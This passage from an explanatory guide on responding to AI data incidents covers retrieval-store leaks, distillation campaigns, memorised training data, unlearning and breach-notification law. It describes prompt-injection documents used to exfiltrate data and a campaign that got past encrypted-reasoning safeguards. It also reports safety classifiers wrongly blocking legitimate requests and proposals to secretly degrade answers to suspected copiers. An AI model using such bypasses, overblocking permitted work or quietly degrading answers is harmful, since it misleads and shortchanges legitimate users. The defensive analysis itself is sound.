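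In most incidents, it doesn't matter whether text can be recovered from embeddings, because each passage is stored with its embedding and the intruder gets both. It matters when a company sends only embeddings to an outside search service, or deletes old documents but forgets to delete their embeddings. In either case, the company should list the documents as exposed. Elaasar and Lopes likewise recommend protecting stored embeddings as carefully as their source text.

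### Containing the leak and repairing the store

The retailer should cut off the affected source, here the customer records, before it copies the evidence. The assistant can keep answering questions from the public catalogue. If the cause is a document with hidden instructions, the retailer should remove that document from the search and block the route by which data could leave, for example by stopping the assistant from loading images from outside addresses. After a database intrusion, it has to close off the intruder's way in and replace the application's database keys, since the intruder may have copied them.

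The retailer should next compare the access rights recorded for every passage with the current rights on its source document, because many stores copy these rights when they index a document and the copy can go out of date. If an employee moves the memo from a public folder to a staff folder on Monday, the index may still list it as public on Friday. Correcting that one entry would not stop others from going out of date, so the retailer should then make the application check the source document's rights at each request, or at least update the index whenever rights change.

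Copies of the exposed text are easy to miss. The application may have saved the answer about the delivery note and serve it to the next person who asks a similar question. The note's text may also be in the assistant's long-term memory, a developer's test database, old backups and the support ticket about the leak. Files and saved chats can also leak directly, and clearing a search index does not protect them. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports an exposure that included both private AI chats and business documents.

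The retailer should then rebuild the index from the corrected documents. Deleting a document from its folder doesn't necessarily remove its passages and embeddings from the index, and some databases only mark an entry as deleted and erase it later. Restoring an old snapshot is quicker, and the Coalition for Secure AI includes safe snapshots among its general containment measures. But a snapshot that is safe from tampering may still contain the delivery note with its old permissions.

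Someone has to look for planted documents before the rebuilt index goes live, or the same instructions will return. The retailer can compare the list of indexed documents with its approved sources and investigate any that nobody recognises. Reviewers should read the text as the model receives it, because hidden words may not be visible on the formatted page. If an intruder had write access, the retailer should also compare every passage with its source, because a list of titles won't reveal an altered sentence in a genuine document.

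To list the affected people, the retailer records whose details each exposed document contains, what kind of details they are, and whether the assistant displayed them or only retrieved them. It then narrows the list to the people named in the retrieved passages. A delivery schedule may name 2,000 customers, but if the application retrieved one passage with 40 names, the other 1,960 were not exposed through that session. After a database intrusion, the retailer can't narrow the list this way unless the database logs identify the rows that the intruder read. A customer who appears in six documents should have one entry with six sources, so that the retailer can tell her everything at once.

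Finally, the retailer should rerun the logged queries as an anonymous visitor and confirm that no restricted passage reaches the context. It should also run them as an authorised employee, because if the employee retrieves no restricted passages either, the search may be broken, and the visitor's result is not evidence that the permissions work.

### Removing a document without changing the model

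If the retailer removes a document from the store and from every copy, the assistant can't retrieve it again, however a visitor phrases the question, and the provider has nothing to repair. If the model has memorised text, it could still reproduce that text from its weights after the retailer deleted the training file.

The retailer often does not need to remove the delivery note. Its drivers still use it, and correcting the permission blocks strangers without interrupting staff. The retailer should delete the note only if it had no good reason to keep it. Neither step takes back text that a visitor has already read or saved.

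Repairing the store stops the assistant from disclosing the man's phone number through retrieval. If the fine-tuned model has also memorised the number from the support chats, changes to the store won't remove it from the model.

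## How does the response to function extraction differ from the response to training-data leakage?

The retailer has repaired its retrieval store, but its fine-tuned model can still produce the man's phone number from the support chats, so someone has to change the model or control its output. Function extraction also happens through a model's answers, and either incident may appear in the logs as thousands of odd requests from a few accounts. But the responses have little in common, because someone copying the model's function needs a great many answers, none of them secret, while a single answer can disclose a phone number.

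Under Zhao and colleagues' definitions, one successful prompt is enough to extract a training text, while someone copying the model's function needs $N$ pairs of prompts and answers. A provider that limits how many pairs a copier can collect therefore reduces the loss, even if some copying continues.

| Stage | Function extraction | Training-data leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The provider, and possibly the public if the copy lacks the original's safeguards | The people and rights holders whose texts leaked, then whoever trained the model |
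| What still leaks if nobody acts | More answers, including those of each new model | The same text, to anyone whose request happens to draw it out |
| Containment | Ban linked accounts, pool their limits, withhold reasoning | Filter the text out of answers, or withdraw the model |
| Repair | Close the routes the copier used; the model needs no repair | Delete the text from the training files and retrain, or suppress it by unlearning |
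| What can be recovered | Evidence for a later claim, but not the answers already collected | Control over future answers, but not text that somebody has already read |
| When the incident can close | When collection has stopped across all the linked accounts and stayed low, though a suspected copy may reopen it | When every version still in use passes the test that exposed the leak, and the developer has traced past disclosures |

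The right-hand column assumes that the text came out through the model. If someone copied the training files from storage, the storage needs to be fixed first. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published responses to AI incidents, includes one such case. Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed internal data, and the company revoked the access token and investigated the possible impact without having to change a model.

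### Banning accounts and pooling their limits

Banning accounts is the most direct way to stop someone from copying a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts it linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the activity increased significantly over the summer.

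These totals are a poor measure of success, because the proxy networks that Anthropic described in February replace each banned account with a new one. A ban only stops the account from collecting more answers, so speed matters more than the number of bans. At an illustrative rate of 200 requests an hour, an account banned after two hours has collected 400 answers, while one that lasts two weeks has collected 67,200. Banning linked accounts together may also help, since an operator who loses them one by one can work out what gave each of them away. OpenAI does this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November account of its defences.

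Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required companies that resell direct access to its models to get approval first. The furniture retailer wouldn't need approval, because it only builds a model into its own application. These checks also put off some honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to access.

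A pooled limit counts the requests of linked accounts together. The July campaign against OpenAI spread 16,000 prompts over about 4,000 users in two days. A daily limit of 500 for the whole group would have let through 1,000 of those prompts, or about 6%. The provider has to find the links first, and it will sometimes link the wrong people. If a university pays for all its students' accounts with one card, for example, some students might find that their classmates had used up the allowance.

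Companies can also warn one another about function extraction. OpenAI shares indicators of compromise with other providers. These are traces, such as network addresses, that help them recognise the same operator. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information about preventing these attacks. This works for function extraction because a list of suspicious accounts doesn't contain what the copier took. It would be a bad way to handle leaked training data, because anyone who received a prompt that draws out a customer's phone number could repeat the leak.

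### Withholding the reasoning

Providers can respond to function extraction by banning the operator behind it. They can also make each answer less useful to a copier, mainly by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

The July campaign bypassed this by carrying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where the model wrote it out in readable form. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation history that produced it. If anyone alters an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also stopped older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning, trained its models to refuse requests for it, and added classifiers that check both requests and outputs. The output check covers the values a model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak through them without appearing in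 the answer.

OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking AI models, which had access only to what an outside user would see and adapted their attacks to the responses.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% success | 0.2% success |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% success | 0.9% success |

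At 0.2%, a copier would need about 270 times as many attempts as before to collect the same amount of reasoning from earlier requests. It would need only 25 times as many for the current request, so a sensible copier would presumably target that instead. The two columns differ in the model and the safeguards, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. The figures come from an internal test in which the attackers didn't have thousands of accounts or months of practice.

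Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence from real traffic suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Real traffic is a better test than a simulation in most respects, but a company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers had switched to a method that was harder to detect, the estimate would fall even though they were still extracting data. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the improvement will last and hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt against the full set of defences.

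OpenAI examined how much a copier loses by getting only summaries of a model's reasoning. It trained one copy of a student model on summaries of a stronger model's reasoning and another copy on the exact reasoning, using programming and defensive security tasks. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components.

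| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after it, largest budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after it, small budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after it, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

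The budget is the amount of text the student may write while it works, about 520,000 tokens at the largest setting and 16,000 at the small one. With a large budget, the student trained on exact reasoning did better on both tests. With a small budget, it did worse on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to reason at greater length than the budget allowed.

The experiment supports withholding exact reasoning, at least for students with a large budget, but it doesn't show that summaries are safe to release. The student trained on summaries still reached 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, and reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on that test from 11.8 points to 7.8. OpenAI used a single student model and plans to try others.

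This protection has some drawbacks for honest developers. Many applications shorten old messages or trim tool results to save money. On the new OpenAI models, such edits discard the reasoning that came after the edited text, so the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, and to use its compression function when the conversation gets too long.

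Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but at an illustrative 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked requests. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so customers may pay for legitimate requests that were refused. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's November document gives no comparable false-positive rate. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement depended on blocking ordinary users' legitimate requests.

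### Should a provider alter the answers it gives to suspected copiers?

The September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, to reduce what the copier gains. A banned operator knows at once that the provider has noticed and opens another account, but one who receives slightly worse training material may spend weeks and a lot of computing power on it before finding out.

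However, the advisory's recommendation could cover two very different practices. A provider might keep the answer correct but leave out intermediate steps or choose wording that is less useful for training a student model. Or it might put mistakes into the answer.

Most of the customers who receive altered answers may be honest. In the earlier illustration, a fairly accurate detector flagged 3,800 copiers and about 10,000 other customers. If the provider altered answers for everyone flagged, nearly three-quarters of the affected customers would be innocent. At 100 requests a day each, those innocent customers would receive about a million altered answers daily.

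A wrongly banned customer sees an error message and complains, so the provider learns of its mistake. A customer who gets subtly worse answers doesn't know to complain, because the change is meant to go unnoticed. That customer might be an engineering firm checking a load calculation, or it could be the furniture retailer. If a copier sends programming questions through the retailer's shopping assistant, the suspicious traffic arrives under the retailer's account, and the provider might then alter the answers that the retailer's real customers get about their refunds.

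According to the advisory, copiers check the answers they collect for countermeasures. Small businesses usually don't, so planted mistakes could harm wrongly flagged customers more than copiers. Even a confirmed proxy network carries traffic from some ordinary users. They may be breaking the provider's terms, but that hardly justifies giving them wrong information about a medicine.

A provider can more easily defend altering answers if it has evidence about a whole campaign and only withholds detail. Deliberate mistakes are much harder to defend, however confident the provider is. Anthropic set itself a stricter condition in February, when it said it was designing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the experience for legitimate customers.

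### Why retraining doesn't undo copying

The copier keeps the collected answers on its own machines, where the provider can't reach them. Retraining the original model will change its future answers, but it won't change the copier's data set or any model trained on it. Retraining could also give the copier a newer model to copy, as the release of a new Claude model did during the MiniMax campaign.

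After function extraction, the useful repairs are to the accounts, the interface and the detection system. The original model doesn't need repair, because it answered correctly and the problem was that people who weren't supposed to collect its answers did so. Generic advice to "retrain/patch models" after an incident, as in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, is therefore misleading here.

The provider can still keep records of the prompts and answers as evidence in case a similar model appears later. These records are the only way to know which skills the copier was after. They also help with safety after the campaign ends, because distillation can pass on a skill such as finding software weaknesses without the original model's refusals. The provider may be the only organisation able to say which dangerous skills somebody has been collecting.

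Closing the incident is therefore partly a matter of judgement. A provider might close it once the linked accounts are gone, the rate of matching prompts has stayed at its usual level for about a month, and other companies have received the indicators. The provider can't wait for proof that no copy exists, because none is available.

### Containing leaked training text

The retailer can start with an output filter that blocks the man's phone number. The filter takes minutes to add and doesn't change the model. It should remove spaces and punctuation before comparing, or the same digits in a different format will get through. It should also check tool calls, for the same reason OpenAI checks them for reasoning.

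A filter works only for text that somebody knows about. If the model has memorised numbers from 40 other chats, a filter that lists one number doesn't protect those customers. The retailer could block every phone number that isn't its own, but then the assistant couldn't read a customer's number back to check it. A better rule would block any customer number that doesn't appear in the current user's record or messages. The list of protected numbers is also sensitive, and should be stored where the assistant can't search it.

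Rate limits can greatly hinder someone copying a model's function, but they are weak protection against leakage of training data. Suppose each request of a certain kind has a 0.2% chance of producing the man's number, the same rate that OpenAI achieved against extraction of earlier reasoning. Someone who tries 500 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Cutting the allowance to 50 attempts lowers that to about 10%, which is still a serious risk for him. The same cut would leave a copier with 90% less data. And if 5,000 visitors each ask once, the model will disclose the number about ten times, even though none of them comes near the limit.

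The retailer can stop the leak completely by withdrawing every version of the model. It can do this fairly easily by going back to the provider's original model, which was never trained on the support chats, though the assistant may perform worse for a few weeks. A provider has a much harder choice because its model may run inside thousands of other companies' products, and it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has already published.

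### Retraining and unlearning

The surest repair is for the retailer to remove every copy of the number from its fine-tuning files and then fine-tune the provider's original model again. Further training of the existing fine-tuned model on the cleaned files would start from a model that has already memorised the number.

In the earlier test, the fine-tuned model completed the number in 6 of 200 runs. If the retrained model never does so in 200 runs with the same settings, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that still leaked 3% of the time would pass this 200-run test only about once in 440 attempts. The retailer should also try other openings, because a clean result with one is little evidence about the rest.

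If the number came from the provider's own training data, the same repair would mean retraining a very large model from scratch, which a provider is unlikely to do for one person. The provider can instead leave the text out of the next model's training set and rely on filters until then, or try machine unlearning.

Machine unlearning adjusts the weights of an existing model to suppress something it has learned. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the text. A common approach looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

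$$\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's loss on the text it should forget, and $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ is its loss on other text it should still handle well. The minus sign means training pushes the model away from the unwanted text, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Pushing too hard makes the model worse at everything else, while pushing too gently may leave the text in the weights and only make it less likely to appear.

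Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether information remains in a model's weights after unlearning. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others, which could not be guessed from the retraining facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some of them should not have restored the others.

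Compressing a model can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantisation, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

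An unlearning method that protects the model's other abilities changes each weight very little, so compression can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. Testing the full model therefore doesn't show whether the unlearning still works in the compressed model that the developer serves.

Leaving text out from the start seems to hold up much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material on biological threats out of the data before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, covering 300 million tokens, and outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

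These experiments tested facts, books, news and technical knowledge, so their percentages don't apply to a phone number that appears in two support chats. The results still suggest treating unlearning as a temporary measure. It makes most sense for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, behind a filter, where nobody else can train or compress it. If the weights have been published, unlearning is weak grounds for telling someone that their data is gone. In either case, the developer should repeat the extraction test each time it fine-tunes the model or changes its compression.

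### One query log with two explanations

Suppose the retailer starts selling other furniture shops access to its fine-tuned support model. One Monday it finds that 40 accounts sharing two payment cards have sent 6,000 similar requests over the past three days. Each request contains the opening lines of a support conversation and asks the model to continue.

| In the log | If someone is copying the model | If someone is looking for memorised chats |
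|---|---|---|
| 6,000 variations of one request | A copy needs many examples | Most openings will produce nothing private |
| 40 accounts on two cards | The operator wants to stay under the limits | The operator wants to stay under the limits |
| Every opening concerns deliveries or refunds | That is the skill worth copying | That is what the private chats are about |
| 300 openings sent ten times each | The copier wants several answers to choose from | Memorised text may appear on a later attempt |

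The table does not settle the matter. There is also an innocent explanation. A chain of 40 shops might be using its old conversations to test the model before signing a contract.

The retailer can quickly check whether training data leaked by searching the 6,000 answers for text from its fine-tuning files. Suppose it finds 12 answers containing the phone numbers of nine of its customers, and the numbers weren't in the prompts or anywhere else in the context. Training data has leaked, regardless of what the sender intended, because the numbers are correct, appear in the files, and are too many to be a coincidence. The retailer still can't tell whether the model's function was copied, because the log shows a data set suitable for training a copy but not whether anybody trained on it.

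Each event can also make the other worse. A copier who wasn't looking for phone numbers now has 12 answers that contain them. A model trained on those answers might memorise the numbers, and the retailer couldn't filter that model's output or retrain it.

| What happened | What the retailer recorded | What the mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | Function extraction | The retailer bans 40 accounts while the model goes on disclosing numbers to other shops, and nine customers hear nothing |
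| Function extraction | Training-data leakage | The retailer pays for retraining that recovers nothing, while the copier continues with the new model |
| Both | Only one of them | The retailer carries out half of the response and closes the case |
| Neither | Function extraction | The retailer loses an honest customer with 40 shops |
| Neither | Training-data leakage | The retailer withdraws a sound model and alarms people for no reason |

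The harm from the first mistake grows with ordinary use. In the log, 12 of 6,000 answers (0.2%) leaked a number. If honest shops send 5,000 requests a day and their requests leak numbers a tenth as often, the model will still disclose about one number a day. The second mistake lets the copier keep collecting answers. If the retailer runs the old model behind a filter for two weeks while it retrains, a copier sending 2,000 requests a day will collect another 28,000.

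On Monday morning, before it knows which explanation is right, the retailer can put a pooled limit on the 40 accounts and a filter on customers' phone numbers. These measures are easy to reverse and together cover both possibilities. It should then search the answers for its training text before it investigates the accounts, because the search takes about an hour and other people's privacy depends on it. The retailer can wait for the result before banning accounts or retraining the model.

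### What playbooks recommend and what organisations do

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists both function extraction and training-data leakage as types of incident, but none of its six worked playbooks covers either. Four cover poisoned training data, retrieval stores or memory, one covers prompt injection, and one covers the theft of cloud credentials.

Responders need to sort the general steps by type of incident before using them. Throttling an interface slows someone who is copying the model's function but does little about a leaked training record. Switching to a safe snapshot of the model doesn't hinder the copying, and it stops a training-data leak only if the snapshot dates from before the model trained on the leaked text.

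Later guidance fills part of the gap for function extraction. The September advisory recommends altering responses, watching for unusual usage and comparing records between companies. In November OpenAI advised other developers to check both answers and tool calls for leaked reasoning, record successful attacks and rerun them whenever the defences change, and agree on enforcement standards with their partners. Both documents are about distillation, and neither explains how to respond to leaked training data. But the advice to rerun old attacks would also suit those leaks well, as long as the developer restricts access to the prompts that worked.

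Popchanovska and colleagues provide some evidence of what organisations do after AI incidents in general. They collected one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three public incident databases, and used a language model to classify the responses in the 6,893 entries that had any. Depending on the database, 30 to 43% of these entries mentioned an investigation, and 34 to 45% mentioned action by a court, the police or a regulator. Only 20 to 25% mentioned restricting or withdrawing a system, and 3 to 4% contained explicit denial or avoidance.

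The study's categories are open to interpretation, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them. The study also doesn't separate function extraction from training-data leakage, so it can't show whether companies treat them differently. It records what the news reported without checking whether a response was carried out or worked.

News reports are especially likely to omit the repairs that matter most after a training-data leak. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record retraining, fine-tuning and changes to monitoring in internal documents, while lawsuits and regulators' orders are more often public. If few news reports mention retraining, that doesn't mean companies rarely retrain. A developer whose model leaks training data also can't learn from these reports which repairs have worked for others.

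## Who must be told, and how soon?

A legal deadline may already be running while the furniture retailer decides whether to retrain its model. EU law gives it 72 hours to report the man's leaked phone number, unless the leak is unlikely to put him at risk. No general law requires it to tell anyone about the leaked refund limit. The duty to notify depends on what leaked and whose it was, so the retailer has to classify the leaked information before it finishes investigating.

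| What leaked | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data of people in the EU, from any asset | The data-protection authority if there is a risk, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority, "without undue delay" for the people |
| Personal data of the kinds listed in a US state's breach law | Affected residents, and often the state's attorney general | Varies by state; 30 days for residents in California |
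| Weights of one of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Five days, under a voluntary code |
| Model function, copied through ordinary accounts | Probably nobody | None |
| The company's own system prompt, without personal data | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Set by the contract |
| Another company's confidential document | That company, if a contract requires it | Set by the contract |
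| Memorised copyrighted text | Nobody automatically, though a court can order disclosure | Set by the court |

### When the 72 hours start

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers the retailer if it sells to people in the EU. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other outcomes. This definition applies regardless of which part of a system held the data, so disclosure of the phone number counts whether it came from a delivery note, a system prompt or the weights.

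Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Its Guidelines 9/2022 allow a short investigation first. But in one of their examples, a third party sends a company evidence of having received a customer's details by mistake, and the Board considers the company aware at once.

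The visitor's screenshot is close to that example, though people can forge screenshots. Suppose it arrives at 10:00 on a Tuesday and the retailer finds the same answer in its completion log at 14:00. The retailer could argue for counting from either time, but 10:00 is safer and puts the deadline at 10:00 on Friday. It shouldn't wait for the replay tests to establish where the number came from, because the authority first needs to know that a stranger received it.

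The AI company that runs the rented model usually handles the customers' data on the retailer's behalf, so it is a processor and the retailer is the controller. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB counts the controller's notification deadline from the time it is told. But the AI company is normally the controller for its own training data and must notify the authority itself about a breach of that data. If the assistant prints an address that isn't in any of the retailer's files, the retailer should alert the AI company immediately. The retailer should also assess whether it has its own duty to notify, since its assistant disclosed the address.

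One phone number shown to one visitor may well fall below the reporting threshold. The disclosure would be more serious if the man were hiding from a violent former partner, which the retailer won't know unless it asks. The retailer must document the breach under Article 33 whether or not it reports it. The three unauthorised sessions that retrieved 240 passages are much less likely to fall below the threshold, because delivery notes contain names and home addresses.

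Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people when the risk to them is likely to be high. It makes an exception for data that unauthorised people can't read, such as data the controller has encrypted. A company whose embeddings have been stolen shouldn't rely on this exception, because researchers have recovered names and whole sentences from embeddings.

### The EU's proposed changes are not yet law

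In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, companies would have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, which is already the test for telling individuals. The proposal would also extend the deadline to 96 hours (Bird & Bird, *Digital Omnibus package*). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes in February 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*).

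The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, kept the higher threshold. Companies would still have to document every breach and assess its risk, with the help of common lists of circumstances that do and don't amount to a high risk.

The higher threshold would spare the retailer from reporting the leak of one phone number, but it could also hide a pattern. A model that has memorised many people's details tends to disclose one person's details at a time, to users of different companies' products. If each company judges its own leak too small to report, no authority will see that the leaks all come from the same model.

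The member states agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported the next day that negotiations could begin only when the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted on 3 November that no right or obligation had yet changed. Two weeks later, netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still applied to companies in early December 2026.

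### US state laws cover fewer kinds of data

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, and most apply only to listed kinds of information, typically a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank account number and its access code. A name and a phone number usually aren't enough. The laws would cover a breach of a retrieval store that exposed job applications with Social Security numbers. The company may have to follow several states' laws, because which ones apply generally depends on where the affected people live.

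California requires a company to give notice when an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted information of the listed kinds, or when the company reasonably believes this has happened. Since 1 January 2026, the company has had to tell affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 residents are affected, it must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of telling them.

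The word "acquired" in California's test matters for a leak through an assistant because a passage can enter the model's context without any of it appearing in an answer. In that case, the visitor probably hasn't acquired it. The retailer's lower count, which includes only passages that appeared in answers, therefore fits the test better than its upper count. But the retailer can rely on the lower count only if its logs are complete enough to show what the visitor saw.

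### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

European authorities have disagreed about whether an LLM stores personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that it doesn't. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps mathematical relations between them, and in the authority's view none of these fragments identifies anyone. The authority knew that models sometimes reproduce training text but didn't think this made the weights a store of personal data. It therefore concluded that storing a model isn't processing under the GDPR, although a system's inputs and outputs can still contain personal data.

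The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish authority's request. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover every method that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

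The evidence on memorisation favours the Board. If a fine-tuned model completes a private phone number that is in neither the prompt nor any public source, it is hard to argue that the weights hold only fragments that relate to no one. The Hamburg argument is more persuasive for a text that appeared once in a huge training set and that nobody can extract. But the Board's test can also handle that case, because it depends on what people can extract from the particular model.

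| Event | If the weights can contain personal data | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant prints a memorised number to a stranger | The retailer has disclosed personal data | The same, because the output is personal data |
| A test shows that the model can print the number, and complete logs show that nobody received it | There has been no disclosure yet, but a request for erasure may reach the model itself | There has been no disclosure, and the retailer only has to control the output |
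| Somebody steals the fine-tuned weights | The theft is a personal data breach, and the 72 hours run | There may be no personal data breach unless the thief gets the model to produce someone's details |

The dispute hardly affects the man whose number the assistant printed, since the output is personal data under both views. It matters most when a model's weights are stolen. A company in that position would be wise to follow the Board's view, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missed one.

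A provider seems to have a weak argument that nobody breached its security if its model disclosed a private phone number in reply to an ordinary question. CADE Project's *EDPB adopts common template for GDPR data breach reports* lists accidental disclosure among the events that can count as a breach. The provider's argument is stronger if the number was already on a public website, as in Meta's case. If the model invented the number, the company has disclosed nothing it held, though the person who gets the calls may have a complaint about inaccurate data.

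The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to settle the question. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing one.

### Stolen weights and copied behaviour

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have five days to send an initial report if a model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of its weights, and 15 days if it has led to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The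 latter could in principle cover a large leak of memorised personal data.

Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as keeping the law's main provisions.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. The developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights are stolen might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within a week but not to California.

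Distillation through ordinary accounts probably isn't reportable under either set of rules. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the person copying the model uses the same interface as every other customer, even if the account is in a false name. SB 53 clearly doesn't cover distillation unless it leads to one of the harms listed in the law.

The European code is more open to interpretation, because it lists weight theft only as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's July campaign exploited a flaw that exposed reasoning the company had encrypted, and a regulator might consider that a breach even though the operators never broke the encryption. The 2024 attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models is also hard to classify, because it extracted real weights through ordinary queries. A company that has signed the code could ask the AI Office before the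 five days are up.

Neither set of rules covers the furniture retailer, which only fine-tunes a model it rents from a provider. If it suspects somebody is copying the model, its main obligation may come from its contract with the provider.

### Telling people voluntarily

Most notification about function extraction is voluntary. Johnson reports that OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and that the company believes other AI models have the same vulnerability. A shared vulnerability is the best reason to tell competitors quickly. OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July, received a report of a similar weakness from outside researchers in August, and published its account on 30 September. Johnson doesn't say when OpenAI shared the information, so it is unclear how long other developers went without a warning.

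Government agencies are the other main route for reporting. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. The memo made distillation a federal concern, but a White House memo can't by itself require private companies to report anything, and Congress had not created such a duty by early December. The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI likewise only recommended sharing intelligence.

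Companies have used these channels to influence policy as well as to warn others. OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Such a disclosure can be accurate and useful, but a committee considering new restrictions on Chinese companies is a different audience from an engineer who needs to block an account.

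Voluntary reports can create privacy problems. A list of suspicious accounts may contain network addresses and payment details, which are often personal data, and some of the people on it will be innocent. The GDPR's introductory text recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. A provider should be able to share an address range and a request pattern without naming the users.

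### Prompts, confidential documents and trade secrets

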